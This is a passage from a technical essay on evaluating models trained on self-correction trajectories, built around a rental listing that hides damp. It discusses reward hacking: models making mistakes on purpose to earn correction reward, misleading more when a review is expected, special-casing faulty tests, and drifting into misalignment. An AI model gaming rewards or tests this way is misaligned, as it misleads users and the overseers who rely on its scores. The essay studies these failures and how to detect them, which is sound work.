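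*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) reports this exploit in its own experiments. In its method, a model answers a question, argues against its answer, judges whether the objection is right, and gives a final answer. The reward is 1 for a right first answer, 0.4 for a right judgment, and 1 for a right final answer, which rises to 2 if the first answer and the objection were both wrong.

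Suppose the objection is wrong, and the model rules correctly and finishes with the right answer. If its first answer was right, it earns 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4. If its first answer was wrong, it earns 0 + 0.4 + 2 = 2.4. A mistake that the model can reliably fix therefore does not lower its score, and because the whole exchange gets a single score, that score rewards the mistake along with the correction.

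To check whether a model makes mistakes on purpose so that it can correct them, researchers can compare its first answers with those of a model at the same point in training that earns nothing for correcting itself. Abbasloo and Cheng found that Qwen3-8B's first answers were right 55.6% of the time across nine benchmarks, up from 53.3% before training. A more direct test would give the model each request twice, once saying that the first listing goes straight to tenants and once saying that it will be reviewed. If the model misleads more often when it expects a review, it has learned to make mistakes on purpose. The remedy is to credit each version only with its own score and give the first draft enough weight.

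### The model revises good answers

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses two rates to measure this. The harm rate $H$ is the share of right first answers that revision makes wrong, and the recovery rate $R$ is the share of wrong ones that it makes right. If a share $A$ of first answers is right, revision changes accuracy by

$$(1 - A)\,R - A\,H$$

A model might fix 60% of its misleading listings when it revises, but make 4% of its honest ones misleading. Revision would then raise the share of honest listings by 8.8 percentage points if 80% were honest at first, but lower it by 0.8 points if 95% were. A habit of revising that helps early in training can therefore do harm later, just because the first answers have improved.

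An average gain can hide many cases where revision made answers worse. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on school maths problems by revising, but it also changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

One remedy is to train on some drafts that need no revision. Another is a gate, a small classifier that determines from the first answer whether to revise it. On yes-or-no reading questions, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using a gate raised it to 86.0%. But for another model on a causal reasoning test, a gate left accuracy at 56.1%, when revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory.

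The same problem arises when a user objects to a good answer. Abbasloo and Cheng had 17 challengers, mostly other models, dispute answers to 327 questions. Training made Qwen3-8B better at defending right answers but worse at accepting valid corrections. When the model had been right and the challenger wrong, it ended with the right answer 53.3% of the time before training and 88.9% after. When the model had been wrong and the challenger right, that rate fell from 84.1% to 53.3%.

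The model's overall accuracy rose from 63.5% to 75.8%, partly because wrong challenges were far more common than right ones in this test. With equal numbers of each, it would have risen only from 68.7% to 71.1%. A team should therefore report accuracy on wrong and right challenges separately. A model that keeps the mention of damp when a landlord complains should still remove it when he explains that a builder fixed the wall last month.

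### The model writes self-criticism that changes nothing

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what reasoning models do after first reaching an answer. Across eight models and five sets of maths problems, over 90% of further reflections left the answer unchanged, and mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This extra text took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

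They then tested whether such text is useful in training. They cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning off at the first answer or let it run to the sixth, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 28 million tokens of each kind. Models trained on the longer reasoning were 4.05 points more accurate. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and better correction for only 0.3.

A second experiment tested the effect of trajectories more directly. Kang and colleagues took about 6,000 problems for which they had two successful records, one that included a corrected mistake and one that only confirmed a right answer. They varied the share of problems for which the training data used the record with the correction, from none to all. Llama-3.1-8B's chance of following a wrong answer with a right one was 5.0% after training with no corrections and 5.3% after training with only corrections. For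 Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 4.1% and 3.6%. At least in maths, training on records of successful correction did not teach the models to correct their mistakes.

To detect empty criticism, a team can measure the share of answers that change after correction and the shares that flip from wrong to right and from right to wrong, as *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) does. Almost every rewrite of a listing alters some words, so a judge should look for changes in substance, such as whether the listing now mentions the damp. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models did better after reflecting on failed attempts at an open-ended task, but in 85% of 567 reflection attempts they repeated the same type of failure. In one example, o4-mini fluently restated a rule against copying existing test questions while choosing a question that the rule prohibited.

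Another useful test is to replace the model's critique with one from another listing before it revises. If the revisions are just as good, the critique had no useful effect.

Rewarding critical-sounding behaviour can make the problem worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a model whose reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it could earn reward for behaviour without getting the answer right. The suggested fix is to reward the behaviour only when the answer is correct. That wouldn't stop a model from adding a pointless critique to an answer that was already right, or from making an error on purpose and then fixing it. Rewarding a critique only when it improves a draft would stop the pointless critiques but strengthen the incentive to make deliberate errors, so a team that does this still has to check the model's first answers.

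### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

A dataset can teach bad behaviour even when every final answer in it is acceptable. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) showed this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* with coding problems whose test cases included an incorrect one. A program could pass that test only by treating it as a special case, which they counted as a hack.

Azarbal and colleagues proceeded in three steps:

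1. **Encourage hacking.** They told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to write special exceptions. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. **Keep only honest programs.** They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and checked them with a judge model and by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. **Train without the instruction.** They removed the encouragement to hack from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers.

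On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the instruction stayed in the training prompts, training on honest answers reduced hacking, as one would expect.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before each program. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning traces, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it considered adding a workaround for the wrong tests, then wrote correct code. Training reinforced this attention to the tests along with the honest programs, and afterwards the model paid attention to the tests without any instruction to hack.

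Training on the same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. But in every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it, so the effect can't depend entirely on hidden quirks that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up from its own text. Azarbal and colleagues found the effect in one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They did not train on the programs with the reasoning removed, which would test their explanation directly.

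Manufactured trajectories may carry the same risk. To get bad drafts, a team may tell a model to write a misleading listing and then correct it, and remove the instruction before training, which is close to the procedure that increased hacking. Masking the draft helps, but any critique or trace the model is still trained on can dwell on how to hide the damp. The trajectory has one advantage over the hacking data, because the model condemns the bad idea in its critique, whereas in many of the coding traces it just moved on. Nobody has tested whether that is enough. The results for GPT-4.1 suggest that the danger is greatest for a model that seldom misleads, because it has little to unlearn and may start considering an option it used to ignore.

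A team can look for this by giving the trained model ordinary requests, such as to write a listing for a dry flat, and counting how often the model mentions concealment in its reasoning.

### Lazy reasoning and harmful requests

Training on reasoning can make a model more misaligned even when the reasoning contains nothing harmful. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, fine-tuned eight open models on maths problems with worked reasoning, then gave them harmful requests. A judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and the misalignment rate was the share that scored 3 or more. Training on the maths reasoning raised this rate by an average of 5.27 percentage points. When the models trained on the same questions but only had to copy out earlier text, the rate changed by −0.05 points, so exposure to the maths questions did not cause the increase.

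Yan and colleagues blamed three habits that save effort: seeking confirmation of a first idea, relying on familiar shortcuts, and following only part of an instruction. To test this, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite one set of long worked solutions into two versions, one with the habits added and one with them removed. Solutions in the two versions were about equally long. The table shows the change in the misalignment rate after training.

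| Model | Habits removed | Habits added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −5.7 | +22.2 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | −6.8 | +21.3 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.3 | +7.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −2.1 | +21.1 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | −0.7 | +5.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +29.2 | +36.0 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −0.7 | +4.6 |

The average rise was 14.9 points with the habits and 1.8 without them. OLMo2-1B was a small exception, and Mixtral became much worse either way, so the habits aren't the whole explanation.

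Self-criticism that only confirms a draft resembles the first habit. Training on a trajectory full of critiques such as "the listing reads well and covers the main points" may therefore weaken a model's refusals as well as waste tokens. The evidence comes from maths solutions, but it is enough to justify filtering out critiques that approve a draft without examining it. An approving critique can still be useful if it names what it checked, for example that the landlord reported no defects.

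### A comparison with the same answers

If a model passes all these checks, the team still doesn't know whether it needed the trajectories. To find out, it can train several copies of one starting model on the same prompts and final answers, varying only what accompanies the answers. For the damp flat, the arms of the experiment would be:

| Arm | Training text | What the arm helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
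| Final answer only | $y_2$ | That good final answers would have been enough |
| First and last version | $y_2$ preferred to $y_0$ | That the benefit requires critiques or middle versions |
| Adjacent pairs | $y_1$ preferred to $y_0$, and $y_2$ to $y_1$ | That the middle version adds nothing to a pair |
| Full trajectory | $y_0, c_1, y_1, c_2, y_2$, with the drafts masked | That the written record adds nothing to the final answer |
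| Shuffled trajectory | The same texts in the wrong order, with $y_2$ still last | That any extra text about the flat would have helped as much |

The shuffled record might contain, in order, the stiff notice, the complaint about hidden damp, the sunny draft, the complaint about the warning-label tone, and the final listing. The words are the same and the loss is computed on the same texts, but each critique follows the wrong draft. A stricter version uses critiques of similar length from other listings, so that the model can't match them to the drafts in the record.

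A content-free control can reproduce much of a gain. When Abbasloo and Cheng replaced the model's objections with a challenge that didn't depend on its answer, the average gain over nine benchmarks fell from 5.90 points to 2.70, so nearly half of it remained without any real disagreement. Training on a shuffled trajectory could also do harm, as mismatched critiques did in critique-guided distillation. If the full trajectory beats the shuffled one, the team should check that the shuffled one hasn't done worse than final answers alone.

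The pair arms require a preference loss, so comparing them with supervised fine-tuning changes both the loss and the data. If every arm first goes through the same supervised stage on $y_2$, they all start from the same point. An extra arm that trains the model to prefer $y_2$ to an unrelated misleading listing for the same flat would test whether the rejected text has to be the draft that was revised into $y_2$.

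Trajectories are longer than final answers, so it is hard to train on equal numbers of tokens from each. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts, with 400 tokens in an average trajectory and 150 in its final answer. One pass over the trajectories uses 4 million tokens, as many as 2.7 passes over the final answers. Kang and colleagues kept the token count equal by dropping problems, which left 6,754 in the dataset with the shortest reasoning and 3,405 in the one with the longest. Their comparison therefore mixes the effect of the reasoning with the effect of problem variety.

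For this comparison, it is better to keep all the prompts and repeat the final answers, then run the final-answer arm again with a single pass in case the repetition hurts. Epifano's experiment on correcting bad medical advice also held the number of training steps fixed, and it added controls for fresh wording and extra good data. The full and shuffled arms need no such adjustment, so they give the cleanest comparison in the design.

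The team should score first answers and revisions separately. Abbasloo and Cheng split Qwen3-8B's 12.3-point gain under challenge into 11.1 points from handling challenges better and 1.3 from better first answers. A model they trained with SCoRe gained 0.9 points from better first answers but lost 1.3 by handling challenges worse.

### Tests that can tell the arms apart

Ordinary listings for damp flats probably won't show a difference between the arms, because every arm trains on good examples of them. Contrast sets, which are groups of test cases that differ slightly but call for different answers, are a harder test. Huang and colleagues found little benefit in training on minimal edits for natural language inference, but still thought such edits valuable for testing. They cite a 2020 study by Gardner and colleagues in which researchers wrote contrast sets by hand. For most datasets, this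 took one to three minutes per example, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand.

A contrast set for the damp flat could have four versions of the landlord's request:

- He painted over a damp stain.
- He painted a dry wall.
- A builder cured the damp before he painted.
- The wall is damp, and he asks for the listing to mention it.

The model passes a set only if it handles all four versions correctly. A model that always mentions damp fails on the dry wall, and one that always avoids "freshly painted" also fails there if the landlord wanted the phrase. If a model is right 90% of the time on each version and its errors are independent, it passes only about 66% of the sets.

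One way to test whether a model can recover from a bad start is to prefill part of its answer with bad text. Full-trajectory training includes bad drafts and final-answer training doesn't, so the prefilled text should come from a different writer than the training drafts and appear at different points in the answer. Some of the prefilled text should be good, so that the model has nothing to recover from.

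New situations should include the car with the failing gearbox, the landlord's inbox, and users who argue back. Abbasloo and Cheng's method is worth copying for the users who argue back: they gave every model the same first answer and the same outside objection, so that only the response to the objection could differ.

Some tests should also resemble the bad drafts, because standard questions can miss what a model learned from them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of open questions, but to 25.0% when a system prompt asked for the answer in a code template. After models had trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, cues related to code could still bring out misaligned behaviour. For listings, a team could ask for an advert in exactly the format of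 the discarded drafts.

Researchers should then train every arm further on the same data, such as ten thousand ordinary property adverts, and repeat all the tests. Fine-tuning can remove some skills and not others, as when it removed backtracking but left refusals intact. The failure rate after this training matters more than how much it rose, since an arm that started with a high rate has less room to get worse.

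### How many prompts and training runs

Suppose one arm misleads tenants in 3% of cases and another in 6%. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the two failure rates, the number of independent prompts needed per arm is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.0855}{0.0009} \approx 750$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the arms are equal. The 0.84 gives 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. At this sample size, the team would expect about 22 failures in one arm and 45 in the other. Distinguishing a 3% failure rate from a 4% rate would take about 5,300 prompts.

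Five arms allow ten pairwise comparisons, and a strict correction for testing them all raises the number of prompts required from 750 to about 1,270. Naming one or two main comparisons in advance keeps that number lower. Using the same prompts in every arm can also reduce it, because it allows prompt-by-prompt comparison. If the worse model fails every prompt that the better model fails, about 250 prompts would be enough.

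It's tempting to reach 750 by taking ten answers to each of 75 prompts. But a model that hides the damp once will probably hide it again when it gets the same request, so the later answers add little information about other requests. If $m$ is the number of answers per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between failures on the same prompt, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{\text{number of answers}}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

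With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, 750 answers give about as much information as 136 independent ones. Abbasloo and Cheng scored 2,616 answers to 327 questions, eight for each, and calculated their confidence intervals by treating each question as a cluster. The versions in a contrast set are also related, so a set of four counts as one cluster.

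More prompts can't make up for too few training runs. Two runs on identical data can end with different failure rates if their random seeds differ. Suppose the true rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With three runs per arm, the difference between two arms has a standard error of 1.2 points, even with unlimited prompts. A 3-point gap is then about 2.4 standard errors, short of the 2.8 needed for significance in a t-test with so few runs. With six runs per arm, the same gap is 3.5 standard errors and the threshold falls to 2.2. The team should first run a few seeds of one arm to measure this variation, then decide how many runs each arm needs.

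If the full and shuffled trajectories give similar results, that doesn't prove that order makes no difference, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. To claim that two arms are equivalent, the team has to decide in advance how large a difference it would ignore. Abbasloo and Cheng similarly set a margin of 5 points before their main runs to test whether a challenge lowers accuracy. Their trained model passed, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.1. For failure rates near 3%, a 5-point margin would be far too wide, since it would treat 3% and 7% as the same.
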